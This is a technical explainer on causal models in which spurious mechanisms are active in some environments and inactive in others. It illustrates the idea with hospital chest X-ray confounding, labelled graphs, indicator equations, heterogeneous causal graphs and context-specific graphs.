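# Causal graphs whose spurious mechanisms switch on and off between environments

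## Causal graphs, environments and spurious associations

A spurious association is a statistical link between a feature and an outcome that the feature does not cause. For example, ice cream sales and shark attacks rise and fall together because both follow the season. Such a link is useful for prediction while it lasts, but a predictor that relies on it can fail in a hospital, year or data source where the process behind the link does not operate. Causal graphs, diagrams of what causes what, can represent that process. The part of the process that creates the link is called a spurious mechanism. It is active in a setting if it operates there and inactive if it contributes nothing.

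Chest X-rays are a well-documented example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. Technicians put a small metal token in the corner of the picture, and the tokens often differ between hospitals. The tokens don't cause pneumonia, but identifying the hospital reveals a good deal about the diagnosis, because 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

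The usual measure here is the AUC, the chance that a ranking places a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (guessing scores 0.5). Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two, and 0.815 on images from Indiana, a hospital system not included in its training. The Indiana figure is rough because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia. Besides the token, most regions of an NIH image were each enough for a network to identify where the image came from.

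### Structural causal models

A structural causal model lists the variables of interest and gives, for each one, the rule that produces it. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) has the rule in its standard form:

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

$\mathrm{PA}_i$ denotes the parents of $X_i$, which are its direct causes among the listed variables. The noise term $U_i$ covers everything else that affects $X_i$, and the noise terms are independent of one another. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left. The rule for each variable is called its mechanism. In probabilistic terms, the mechanism is the conditional distribution $P(X_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i)$, and the product of these over all variables is their joint distribution. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives a directed graph, which in the standard case has no cycles.

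Mount Sinai alone provides a small example. Its inpatient wards and emergency department used scanners from different makers, and the emergency department's images carried distinctive text. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of portable X-rays from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. Let $D$ be the department, $Y$ pneumonia, $M$ the text mark, and $L$ the cloudy patch that pneumonia leaves on the lung image. A plausible graph has the arrows $D \to Y$, $D \to M$ and $Y \to L$, and no arrow between $M$ and $Y$.

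An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the others alone. Stamping the mark on every image replaces the rule for $M$ with $M := 1$, which removes the arrow from $D$ to $M$ and changes nobody's health. Among images that were not altered this way, marked ones show pneumonia less often, because the mark indicates the emergency department. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with an espresso machine. The gauge normally indicates the boiler pressure, but breaking it so that it reads zero does not change the pressure. An intervention is "hard" if it holds a variable at a constant and "soft" if it alters the function or the noise. One variable causes another if forcing the first to different values changes the distribution of the second.

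Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. In the Mount Sinai graph, the mark and pneumonia are dependent, but they are independent given the department. Among ward patients, for example, the mark doesn't help predict who has pneumonia. This follows from the graph because every variable in a structural causal model is independent of its non-descendants given its parents.

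An environment, sometimes also called a "context" or "regime", is a setting whose data share one distribution, such as a hospital, a period or a data source. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, treat each environment as the result of intervening on some of the mechanisms of a single shared model. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that only a few mechanisms differ between environments, such as two hospitals. They follow the common convention of keeping the same graph, with the same parents for every variable, in all environments. This convention is awkward when a mechanism switches off, because its arrow stays in the graph although it no longer represents an effect. Invariant prediction uses differences between environments to help identify the causes of an outcome, which can work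 provided that the environments differ in the ways described in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026).

### Three sources of spurious association

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) distinguish three processes that can create an association between a feature and an outcome it does not cause. They take their terms from the causal account in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021).

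In the simplest of them, the outcome produces the feature, $Y \to Z$. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) uses the older name for this, reverse causation. A patient with a collapsed lung gets a chest tube, the tube shows up on the X-ray, and a network can detect the tube more easily than the collapse. The cloudy patch $L$ is also an effect of the disease, so a strictly causal definition treats it the same way as the tube, but radiologists would not want to give it up. Pneumonia clouds the lung in every hospital, while the tube is missing from patients who have not yet been treated. So "spurious" describes how the association arises and does not settle whether a predictor should use the feature. Veitch and colleagues leave that judgement to the analyst and the application.

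The second source is a common cause, $Z \leftarrow U \to Y$, where $U$ is often unrecorded. For the Mount Sinai mark, $U$ is the department. Veitch and colleagues give the example of online reviews. If people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book reviews also collect more "helpful" votes, then cheerful wording will be associated with helpfulness even if it has no effect on the votes. In practice the two sources can be hard to tell apart. A doctor may have sent a patient to the ward *because* of the pneumonia, in which case the arrow runs from $Y$ to the department $D$ and the mark is an indirect effect of the outcome.

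Under selection, the feature and the outcome both influence whether a case enters the data. If $S = 1$ marks a recorded case, the analyst sees $P(Y, Z \mid S = 1)$ instead of $P(Y, Z)$. Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) give the example of a car mechanic in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*. A car starts if its battery is charged and its starter works, and these two conditions may be unrelated across all cars. But the mechanic sees only cars that failed to start, and among those, a charged battery means a broken starter.

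Selection determines which cases are recorded, but it adds no causal arrow between $Y$ and $Z$; the arrows run from $Y$ and $Z$ into $S$. In the workshop, selection did not make the battery act on the starter. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe selection as a change to how the data are gathered, not to how they are generated. Some diagrams represent selection with a two-headed edge between two variables, and Chen and colleagues show when this is legitimate. The edge stands for a dependence whose details the modeller has left out, and it does not mean that either variable acts on the other. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013) points out that larger samples collected the same way tend to reduce sampling error but leave selection bias unchanged.

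Common causes and selection also have different effects when they change between environments. Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, consider a model with exactly one hidden variable. If that variable is a common cause and its distribution changes, only the observed mechanisms of its direct effects change. If the selection rule changes instead, the observed mechanisms of all variables upstream of $S$ change. Suppose $W$ causes $X$, and the data include only cases where a noisy measure of $X$ exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold changes the recorded distributions of both $W$ and $X$, although the processes that generate them stay the same. The paper's theorem holds for almost all parameter values and requires two environments that differ only in the hidden variable's mechanism.

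### Weaker, reversed, absent

An association can change between environments in three ways, with quite different consequences. Suppose the outcome $Y$ generates a feature $Z$ by the rule $Z := bY + \text{noise}$. The mechanism may vary in strength, say from $b = 1$ to $b = 2$, reverse sign, say from $b = 1$ to $b = -1$, or be absent, with $b = 0$. When it is absent, $Z$ still has a value for every patient, but that value is pure noise and the arrow from $Y$ to $Z$ is inactive. If the mechanism is present in one environment and absent in another, $Y$ and $Z$ are dependent in the first and independent in the second, which statisticians call context-specific independence. The 2013 paper on selection bias gives a medical example in which a drug affects survival in women but not in men. The arrow from drug to survival then belongs in the graph of the whole population but is missing from the graph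 of the men.

The best-known test in this field combines the first two. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) coloured images of handwritten digits red or green so that the colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The strength of the association therefore varied in training, and its sign flipped at test. No environment had 50% agreement, which would have made colour uninformative. Grunenwald and colleagues also reverse the association at test. A predictor that uses only colour is right 10% of the time on the reversed digit images, but would be right half the time if the colour were random. Poor scores under reversal are therefore weak evidence about how much accuracy a predictor loses when the mechanism is absent.

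### Pooled training

The ordinary way to use data from several environments is to merge them and fit one predictor $f$ that makes the average error as small as possible:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one case and $n$ counts the cases from all environments together. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Nothing in the formula refers to causes, or to which environment a case came from.

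A short calculation shows why pooled training picks up spurious features. Suppose a predictor makes errors $r = Y - f$, and consider adding a small multiple $b$ of a feature $Z$ to it. The average squared error becomes

$$E[(r - bZ)^2] = E[r^2] - 2b\,E[rZ] + b^2 E[Z^2].$$

If $E[rZ]$ is nonzero, some small $b$ of the right sign lowers the error, and a procedure that minimises error will use it. In the merged data, $E[rZ]$ is the average of its values across environments, weighted by each environment's share of the cases. A mechanism active in only one of five training environments still makes that average nonzero, so the feature gets some weight. It would get none only if the associations cancelled exactly, for instance if a positive association in one environment were offset by an equally large negative one in another. Kaddour and colleagues consider reliance on such associations a desirable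 property of the method rather than a flaw, because ignoring them would be wasteful unless the model is meant to ignore them.

Zech and colleagues tested this directly by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. They then set the rate to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other hospital, which made the hospital a strong predictor of pneumonia. The network relied on it more, so its score rose to 0.899 at the two training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

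A predictor can rely heavily on a spurious feature even when a good causal feature is available. Arjovsky and colleagues work through a model in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in $Y$ and of variance 1 in $X_2$. The best linear predictor within one environment gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. At $\sigma^2 = 10$, the cause gets a weight of about 0.09 and the effect about 0.91. The effect gets more weight because it is a less noisy measurement of $Y$, and it remains so until the mechanism that produces $X_2$ changes.

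### The running example

A close relative of that model, with switches added, is simple enough to work out by hand. It has one causal feature $C$, an outcome $Y$ and several spurious features $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$:

$$C \sim N(0,1), \qquad Y = C + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad Z_k = s_k Y + \varepsilon_k$$

The noise terms are independent of each other and of $C$, and each has variance 1. The switch $s_k$ is 1 when mechanism $k$ is active and 0 otherwise, and it is constant within each environment. The predictor estimates $Y$ from $C$ and all the $Z_k$. The rule that produces $Y$ from $C$ is the same in every environment.

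For example, let $C$ be a patient's exposure to an infection and $Y$ the severity of the illness. The $Z_k$ are features that hospital routine adds to the records of very sick patients, such as a portable scan or a particular ward code. A hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone has the switch for that feature at 0. Here the outcome generates the spurious features, which is the simplest of the three sources. Modeling a common cause would mean replacing $Y$ in the last equation with a hidden variable that also affects $Y$. An environment is a list of zeros and ones, one for each switch. With ten spurious features there are 1,024 possible lists, and the training data will usually cover only a few of them.

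## Formal models of mechanisms that switch on and off

In the running example, a switch is a 0 or 1 that multiplies one term of one equation. Other models put the switch in a table of probabilities, in a coefficient that can reach zero, or in a random gate on an arrow. The choice matters in practice because the models differ in whether a hospital's patients can cause a switch to flip, and in how much they imply about a combination of switch settings that no training hospital had.

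### Independence that holds in one context

The oldest of these models is not causal. A Bayesian network is a directed graph in which every variable has a table of probabilities, with one row for each combination of its parents' values. In *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (2013, first presented in 1996), Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues noticed that such tables often contain identical rows. In their example, a binary variable $X$ has three binary parents, $U$, $V$ and $W$, so its table has eight rows. But if $U$ is true, the distribution of $X$ is the same whatever $V$ and $W$ are, so four of the rows are identical and five distributions are enough. The graph can't show this, because its arrows from $V$ and $W$ to $X$ can't depend on the value of $U$.

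Their definition covers the missing case. Let $X$, $Y$, $Z$ and $C$ be separate sets of variables, and let $c$ be one particular value of $C$. Then $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ in the context $c$ if

$$P(X \mid Z, c, Y) = P(X \mid Z, c) \quad \text{whenever } P(Y, Z, c) > 0.$$

Ordinary conditional independence given $Z$ and $C$ would require this for every value of $C$. Context-specific independence requires it for one.

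An arrow from $Y$ into $X$ is "vacuous" in a context if the context makes $X$ independent of $Y$. To find other independences in that context, one deletes the vacuous arrows and applies d-separation, the standard rule for reading independences off a graph by tracing the paths between two variables. Boutilier and colleagues proved that, for variables with a finite number of values, every independence found this way holds. The procedure can miss independences that result from numerical coincidences in the probabilities.

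The graph of a Bayesian network doesn't show which rows of its probability tables are repeated. *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Pensar, Nyman and colleagues, 2013) adds this information as labels on the arrows. It borrows an example about a guard who watches people approach a secured building and notes each person's gender and whether they wear a badge. Spies always wear one, to fool the guard, and visitors never do. Among workers, women wear badges more often than men. Gender therefore affects badge-wearing only for workers, so the arrow from gender to badge gets the label {spy, visitor}, which lists the cases where gender has no effect. The label reduces the number of probabilities the model needs from 11 to 9, because male and female spies share one badge probability, as do male and female visitors.

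In general, the label on an arrow lists the values of the child's *other* parents at which the arrow vanishes. For an arrow from $X_i$ to $X_j$, with $L$ standing for the other parents of $X_j$, the label is

$$\mathcal{L}_{(i,j)} = \{x_L : X_j \perp X_i \mid X_L = x_L\},$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". A label may not list every possible context, since an arrow that never operates doesn't belong in the graph. Without its labels, the drawing is a union graph, which contains every arrow that is active in at least one context.

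For the running example, one would add the environment $E$ as a parent of every spurious feature. The label on the arrow from $Y$ to $Z_k$ then lists the environments where $s_k = 0$. (The original definitions exclude continuous variables such as these, but the label has the same meaning.)

A union graph can make spurious associations look more common than they are. Suppose a hidden variable $U$ affects the feature $Z$ only in hospital 1 and the outcome $Y$ only in hospital 2. The union graph contains $Z \leftarrow U \to Y$, the usual structure for a common cause. Yet $U$ creates no association between $Z$ and $Y$ within either hospital, because each hospital has only one of the two arrows. Pensar and colleagues give abstract examples of this kind, in which one finds the independence only by checking each context separately.

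### Labels with a causal meaning

A labelled graph on its own describes independences, but not the effects of interventions. *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* (Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen, 2020) treats the arrows as causal. In its simplest example, the dose of an antibiotic affects the number of bacteria unless a mutation has made the bacteria resistant. The arrow from dose to bacteria is labelled "mutation present", the condition that switches it off.

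They then treat an intervention as one more switch. Each variable $X$ gets an extra parent $I_X$. When $I_X = 0$, $X$ depends on its usual parents. When $I_X = 1$, the arrows from those parents are vacuous and someone outside the system sets $X$. The distribution of $Y$ after someone sets $X$, written $P(Y \mid do(X))$, is then an ordinary conditional probability, $P(Y \mid X, I_X = 1)$. On this account, a hospital that stops using a routine and an experimenter who sets a variable both switch off arrows, though the experimenter switches off every usual arrow into the variable and the hospital may switch off only one.

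Knowing where the switches are can reveal a causal effect that the plain graph can't. Take two clinics. A patient's recovery $Y$ may depend on a drug $X$ and on how ill the patient was, $L$, which nobody recorded. In clinic $A = 0$ a lottery decides who gets the drug, so the arrow from $L$ to $X$ is off. In clinic $A = 1$ the doctors choose by severity, but their supply has expired and does nothing, so the arrow from $X$ to $Y$ is off. Tikka and colleagues derive the formula for this arrangement of switches:

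$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = p_0\,P(Y \mid X, A=0) + p_1\,P(Y \mid A=1)$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of patients who attend clinic 0 and clinic 1. Suppose both are one half. In clinic 0, 60% recover with the drug and 40% without it, and in clinic 1 half recover overall. If everyone were given the drug, 55% would recover, and if nobody were, 45% would. Without the two labels, we could not work out this effect from the same data, because severity is unrecorded.

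The method requires the labelled graph in advance, though, and much of the difficulty with spurious features is getting the labels right. Deciding that an effect *cannot* be worked out is also NP-hard for graphs with labels, whereas fast procedures exist for graphs without them.

### An indicator in the equation

The switch can also go directly into a structural equation. Günther, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables*, use the form

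$$Y := \mathbb{1}(R)\, g(X) + \eta_Y$$

where $\mathbb{1}(R)$ is 1 if the switch $R$ is on and 0 otherwise, $g$ is a function and $\eta_Y$ is noise. With $R$ off, only the noise is left, so the equation implies a context-specific independence. The reverse does not hold, since an independence can also appear because the data cover too narrow a range of $X$.

Turning $R$ off is a soft intervention on $Y$ because it removes the influence of $X$ but leaves the noise in place. The switches in the running example do the same. In a more general version of the equation, a different function applies when the first one switches off, as when a hospital replaces one scanning routine with another.

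$R$ is an ordinary variable of the model here, so it can have causes. The motivating case comes from climate science. Dry soil reflects heat, which creates a feedback that wet soil doesn't have. Dryness therefore switches the feedback on, and rain, which is part of the same system, can switch it off by wetting the soil. Similarly, a hospital may start scanning patients at the bedside because so many of them are too ill to move.

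When a switch has causes of its own, sorting the data by its value can make unrelated causes appear related. Suppose a hospital uses bedside scanning ($R = 1$) on days when flu admissions plus staff absences exceed some limit, and that admissions and absences are otherwise unrelated. Among the bedside-scanning days, a day with few flu admissions must have had many absences, so the two are associated. A charged battery and a broken starter are associated in the mechanic's workshop for the same reason. An analyst who drew a separate graph for each value of $R$ would add an edge between admissions and absences, although neither affects the other.

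Günther and colleagues avoid this by defining the graph for $R = r$ from the equations after the intervention $do(R = r)$, rather than from the independences among the days with that value. The false edge is then wrong, even though the dependence is in the data. They see this as the main difference from labelled graphs, which describe the independences in a dataset but leave open which mechanisms produce them. Inferring the mechanisms correctly is important for spurious features because the question is whether a mechanism operates in a new hospital, and an association among selected cases can suggest a mechanism that doesn't exist.

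### A coefficient that can reach zero

The term "heterogeneous causal graph" comes from research on why the same event harms some people and not others. Watson, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *On Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Heterogeneous Causal Graphs*, let the graph itself vary with a person's characteristics. Their model has baseline characteristics $X$, a treatment or event $A$, mediators $M$ through which $A$ may act, and a final outcome $Y$. With one characteristic and one mediator, the linear version is

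$$A = \delta_X X + \varepsilon_A$$

$$M = \beta_X X + \beta_A A + \beta_{XA} XA + \varepsilon_M$$

$$Y = \gamma_X X + \gamma_A A + \gamma_{XA} XA + \gamma_M M + \varepsilon_Y$$

The interaction term $XA$ is the product of the characteristic $X$ and the treatment $A$. It makes $X$ a moderator, a variable that changes how strongly another variable acts. The product has its own node in the graph, with no parents, which keeps the equations linear. $X$ also has no parents, $Y$ affects nothing else in the model, and no unmeasured variable may be a common cause of variables in the model.

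Now fix $X = x$. The product $XA$ becomes $xA$, and the last equation turns into

$$Y = \gamma_X x + (\gamma_A + \gamma_{XA}x)\,A + \gamma_M M + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The first term is a constant, and the bracket is the direct effect of $A$ on $Y$ for people with this value of $X$. Similarly, the effect of $A$ on the mediator becomes $\beta_A + \beta_{XA}x$. The graph with these effects on its arrows is the heterogeneous causal graph for $x$. An algorithm called interactive structural learning provides the coefficients, and substituting any value of $x$ then gives the graph for that value.

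For example, let $X$ be 0 or 1, with $\gamma_A = 2$ and $\gamma_{XA} = -2$. The direct effect of $A$ on $Y$ is 2 for people with $X = 0$ and $2 - 2 = 0$ for people with $X = 1$. When $X = 1$, $A$ drops out of the equation for $Y$ and the arrow $A \to Y$ disappears. If half the population has $X = 1$, the average direct effect is 1, even though each person's effect is either 0 or 2.

The treatment may still affect the outcome for people with $X = 1$, even though they have no direct arrow. If $\beta_A = 1$, $\beta_{XA} = 0$ and $\gamma_M = 0.5$, the treatment raises the mediator by 1, which raises the outcome by 0.5. The total effect is then 0.5 in this group and 2.5 in the other. A total effect of zero would not prove that an arrow is missing, because a direct effect of $-0.5$ would exactly cancel the indirect one while both routes remained active.

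This works as a switch when the moderator $X$ is a yes-or-no variable, because the arrow then disappears for a whole group. If $X$ is continuous, $2 - 2x$ is zero only at $x = 1$, and the arrow is present on either side of that point, with effects of opposite sign. A linear interaction with age, for example, therefore removes the arrow for practically nobody. Groups in this model can differ in the sign of an effect but not in the direction of an arrow.

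Watson and colleagues applied the model to trauma survivors, with insomnia before the trauma as the event and post-traumatic stress disorder three months after it as the outcome. The direct, indirect and total effects were at least marginally significant for men and not significant for women. This doesn't show that the arrow is absent for women, since a nonzero effect can be too small or too uncertain to reach significance.

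#### Applying the model to a spurious feature

Watson and colleagues' paper is about treatments and doesn't discuss spurious features, so what follows is an application of their model. Let the environment label $E$ take the moderator's place, with $E = 0$ for one hospital and $E = 1$ for another. In the running example the severity of the illness, $Y$, acts on the spurious feature $Z$. Severity therefore takes the place of the treatment, and the feature takes the place of the final outcome:

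$$Z = \lambda_E E + \lambda_Y Y + \lambda_{EY} EY + \varepsilon_Z$$

With $\lambda_Y = 1$ and $\lambda_{EY} = -1$, the coefficient on $Y$ is 1 in the first hospital and 0 in the second, so the arrow $Y \to Z$ exists only in the first. The switch in the running example is $s = \lambda_Y + \lambda_{EY}E$. The added term $\lambda_E E$ allows the average of $Z$ to differ between hospitals for reasons unrelated to anyone's illness. The causal feature $C$ is included among the baseline variables and has no interaction term of its own.

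The original model's conditions also apply, and some are doubtful here. The moderator must have no parents, so nothing about the patients may influence which hospital they are in. This fails if ambulances take the most severe cases to the second hospital. The model also assumes that there are no unmeasured variables, which is false if the feature and outcome have an unrecorded common cause. If the spurious association comes from selection, there is no arrow between $Y$ and $Z$ whose coefficient could go to zero.

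### Random gates on single arrows

In all the models so far, the value of the switch determines whether an arrow operates. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) makes the arrows random as well. Its main example is the retina, where a cell's type influences which other cells it connects to. An experimenter may observe the cells' activity but not their types or connections.

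The model generates its variables in a fixed order. Each variable $j$ has a value $V_j$ and a context $\beta_j$, such as a cell type. For each later variable $i$, a gate $A_{ji}$ opens at random with a probability that depends on $\beta_j$. The variables with open gates to $i$ are its parents, and the context of $i$ depends on their contexts. Once all the gates and contexts are set, each variable gets a mechanism suited to its context and parents, and these mechanisms produce the values.

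Each arrow carries what the paper calls a message:

$$M_{i \leftarrow j} = A_{ji}\, H_{i \leftarrow j}(V_j), \qquad V_i = F_i\big(\{M_{i \leftarrow j}\}_{j<i},\, U_i\big)$$

$H$ transforms the value of the source, $F$ combines all incoming messages with the noise $U_i$, and a closed gate sets the message to zero. The model is an ordinary structural causal model if every gate and mechanism is fixed, and a labelled graph if each gate is a fixed function of an observed context.

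Random gates allow a mechanism to be active for some patients and not others within one hospital. Suppose severity of illness $Y$ affects the feature $Z$ through a gate $A$ that is open ($A = 1$) for a random half of the patients and closed ($A = 0$) for the rest, so that $Z = AY + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. Among patients of severity $Y$, $Z$ has mean $0.5Y$ and variance $1 + 0.25Y^2$. If the mechanism instead acts on every patient at half strength, so that $Z = 0.5Y + \varepsilon$, the mean is the same but the variance is 1. An analyst who looks only at the slope therefore can't distinguish the two cases, but could do so from the spread of $Z$ among very ill patients.

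Orujlu and colleagues produced a similar ambiguity in a detailed computer simulation of the retina. In one version, they blocked 40% of the connections from light-sensitive cells to the next layer and strengthened the rest to keep the average signal about the same. They then held single light-sensitive cells at a chosen voltage. The altered retina responded much like the original, with an average discrepancy of 0.044 on a measure that is zero for identical distributions. When they instead set the strength of all open connections to a test value, the discrepancy was 0.131. They simulated only two patches of retina, so the threefold difference is rough, but its direction matches their theory.

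The model defines interventions on arrows, such as setting the strength of a connection, alongside interventions on variables. Setting a context can change which arrows form downstream, while setting a value leaves the arrows unchanged. Replacing a message alters only one arrow, and has no effect if the gate is closed. The paper illustrates the difference with two machines, one computing $x(y+z)$ and the other $xy + xz$, which give the same output for any inputs. When $x = 2$ and $y = z = 1$, replacing the 2 with a 3 on just one wire that carries $x$ into a multiplication makes the first machine give 6 and the second give 5.

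Despite this flexibility, the fixed order rules out feedback within a single round, and a gate can't depend on values from that round, because all the gates exist before any value does. To represent the soil that switches its own feedback, a modeler would have to put past moisture into the context or split the process into time steps. If nobody can observe or set the contexts, data on the values alone can't fully determine how the contexts produce the gates.

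### How the models differ

| Model | What the switch acts on | Can other variables cause the switch? | Possible interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled graph | An independence between a variable and one parent | Yes, the contexts are values of ordinary variables | None in the original form; the causal version adds an intervention switch for each variable |
| Equation with an indicator | One term of an equation | Yes, including variables in the same system | Setting the indicator or any other variable |
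| Heterogeneous causal graph | A coefficient, which can also take values other than zero | No, moderators have no parents | Setting the moderator, treatment or mediator |
| Partially observed structural causal model | The message along one arrow | Yes, through context variables | Setting a context, a value or a single message |

In the running example, all four models are equivalent because each switch is constant within an environment and nothing in the model causes it. They differ in more complicated situations. If a mechanism's strength varies between hospitals, a coefficient describes it better than a label. If a hospital adopts a routine in response to its patients, the model needs an indicator with causes, and the heterogeneous graph would misdescribe the routine. Random gates are worth their extra complexity mainly when a mechanism operates for only some patients in a hospital. Otherwise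 they add unknowns that may not be identifiable from ordinary records.

### Separate switches and whole-graph contexts

We can describe a set of hospitals with several switches by giving each hospital its own complete graph, or by keeping one list of mechanisms and recording which are on in each hospital. The first approach quickly becomes unmanageable, because $k$ separate yes-or-no switches can produce up to $2^k$ graphs.

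Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts*, illustrate this with a map of 100 by 100 points. One causal link operates in the southern half and another in the eastern half. That makes two switches but four contexts, one for each quarter of the map. Their general model gives every arrow its own indicator:

$$X_i^t = \eta_i^t + \sum_j R_{ij}(t)\, f_{ij}(X_j^t)$$

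Here $t$ is a time or a place, $\eta_i^t$ is noise, and $R_{ij}(t)$ is 1 where the arrow from $X_j$ to $X_i$ operates and 0 elsewhere. The functions $f_{ij}$ don't change, so the indicators $R_{ij}(t)$ determine the whole graph. The equation can't represent a mechanism that weakens gradually, which limits its use for spurious features that vary in strength.

Separate switches also make better use of data. Suppose there are 10,000 patient records and ten switches, each on for half the records independently of the others. Splitting the records by whole-graph context leaves about ten in each of 1,024 groups, too few to estimate much. But any single mechanism still has about 5,000 records with its switch on and 5,000 with it off. Orujlu and colleagues recommend their gates partly because the gates let one pool data across contexts without listing every possible graph.

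The bigger advantage concerns combinations that never occurred. Rabel and Runge distinguish the potential states of a model, all $2^k$ of them, from the states that the data actually reach. In the running example the distribution for any setting of the switches is

$$P(c, y, z_1, \dots, z_K \mid s) = P(c)\,P(y \mid c)\prod_{k=1}^{K} P(z_k \mid y, s_k).$$

Each factor on the right involves at most one switch, so seeing every switch in both positions is enough to know all the factors. Two hospitals could suffice, one with all ten mechanisms on and one with all ten off. Multiplying the factors then gives the other 1,022 combinations.

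The mechanisms carry over to a new combination, but the weights of a predictor do not. With two spurious features, the best predictor of $Y$ is $(C + Z_1)/2$ in a hospital where only the first is active, $(C + Z_2)/2$ where only the second is active, and $(C + Z_1 + Z_2)/3$ where both are. The weight of one third appears in neither of the first two predictors. Someone who knew the mechanisms could calculate the third predictor without any records from a hospital where both features are active, but someone who had only the first two predictors could not.

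The choice of moderator in a heterogeneous causal graph similarly affects whether the model has a coefficient for a new hospital. If the moderator is the hospital's name, each hospital gets its own coefficient, so a new hospital has none. But if the moderator is a practice, such as whether the hospital scans everyone at the bedside, the model can use the coefficient already estimated from other hospitals with the same practice.

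All this depends on causal modularity, the principle that flipping one switch leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Rabel and Runge base their approach on this principle. The positions of the switches can still be related. For example, wealthy hospitals may tend to have two routines at once, which makes some combinations rare but doesn't change what either routine does.

The assumption can fail without showing in the data. Suppose the second feature follows $Z_2 = s_2(1 + s_1)Y + \varepsilon_2$, so that severity shows up twice as strongly in the ward code when the hospital also scans at the bedside. The coefficient is 2 in the hospital with every mechanism on and 0 in the hospital with every mechanism off. A model with separate switches fits both hospitals perfectly and attributes the 2 to the second switch alone. It then predicts a coefficient of 2 for a hospital with only the second mechanism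 on, where the true value is 1. Data from a third hospital, with one switch on and the other off, could have revealed the mistake.

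## What a missing edge in one environment means

A feature and an outcome can be unrelated in one hospital's records either because the mechanism that links them is switched off there, or because the mechanism works but none of the hospital's patients reach the values at which it acts. The records can look the same in both cases, but only in the second could a new group of patients bring the link back without any change in how the hospital works.

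### The freezing example

Rabel, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems*, illustrate the second case with three variables. The season $R$ is 0 in winter and 1 in summer, $T$ is the temperature, and $Y$ depends on temperature only above freezing. $Y$ might be the water running off a snowfield, for instance. The arrows are $R \to T \to Y$, and a simple equation with this behaviour is

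$$Y := \max(T, 0) + \eta_Y$$

where $\eta_Y$ is noise. Suppose summer days range from 5 to 25 °C and winter days from −15 to −1 °C. In summer each extra degree adds one unit of run-off. In winter $\max(T,0)$ is zero every day, so $Y$ is pure noise and independent of $T$. Yet the equation is the same all year and doesn't mention the season. Winter only moves the temperature to where the equation is flat.

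By contrast, the switch from the previous section, $Y := \mathbb{1}(R)\,g(X) + \eta_Y$, removes a term from the equation. Rabel and Runge give the example of closing a window, which stops heat exchange between a room and the outside air.

An environment's support is the range of values that occur in it. Günther and colleagues call the difficulty of telling these two cases apart the support problem.

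### Three graphs

Günther and colleagues defined three graphs to keep the cases separate, and Rabel and colleagues then studied what follows when the graphs differ. All three use the same rule. There is an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ if the equation for $Y$, restricted to a given range of values, still varies with $X$. The graphs differ in which equations and which range they use:

| Graph | Equations | Range of values |
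|---|---|---|
| Union graph | The original ones | All environments combined |
| Descriptive graph for $R = r$ | With $R$ set to $r$ | Environment $r$ only |
| Physical graph for $R = r$ | With $R$ set to $r$ | All environments combined |

(Since $R$ is constant within an environment, the last two graphs take any arrows to or from $R$ from the union graph.)

In the freezing example, setting $R$ to winter doesn't change the equation for $Y$. The descriptive graph for winter has no arrow from $T$ to $Y$ because $T$ makes no difference in that equation over winter temperatures. The physical graph for winter keeps the arrow because $T$ does make a difference over the whole year's temperatures. In the switch model, setting $R = 0$ reduces the equation to $Y := \eta_Y$, which doesn't contain $T$, so the arrow disappears from both graphs.

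| | Freezing: $Y := \max(T,0) + \eta_Y$ | Switch: $Y := \mathbb{1}(R)\,g(X) + \eta_Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Union graph | $R \to T \to Y$ | $X \to Y \leftarrow R$ |
| Descriptive graph, $R = 0$ | $R \to T$, with no arrow into $Y$ | $R \to Y$, with no arrow from $X$ |
| Physical graph, $R = 0$ | $R \to T \to Y$ | $R \to Y$, with no arrow from $X$ |
| Either graph, $R = 1$ | Same as the union graph | Same as the union graph |

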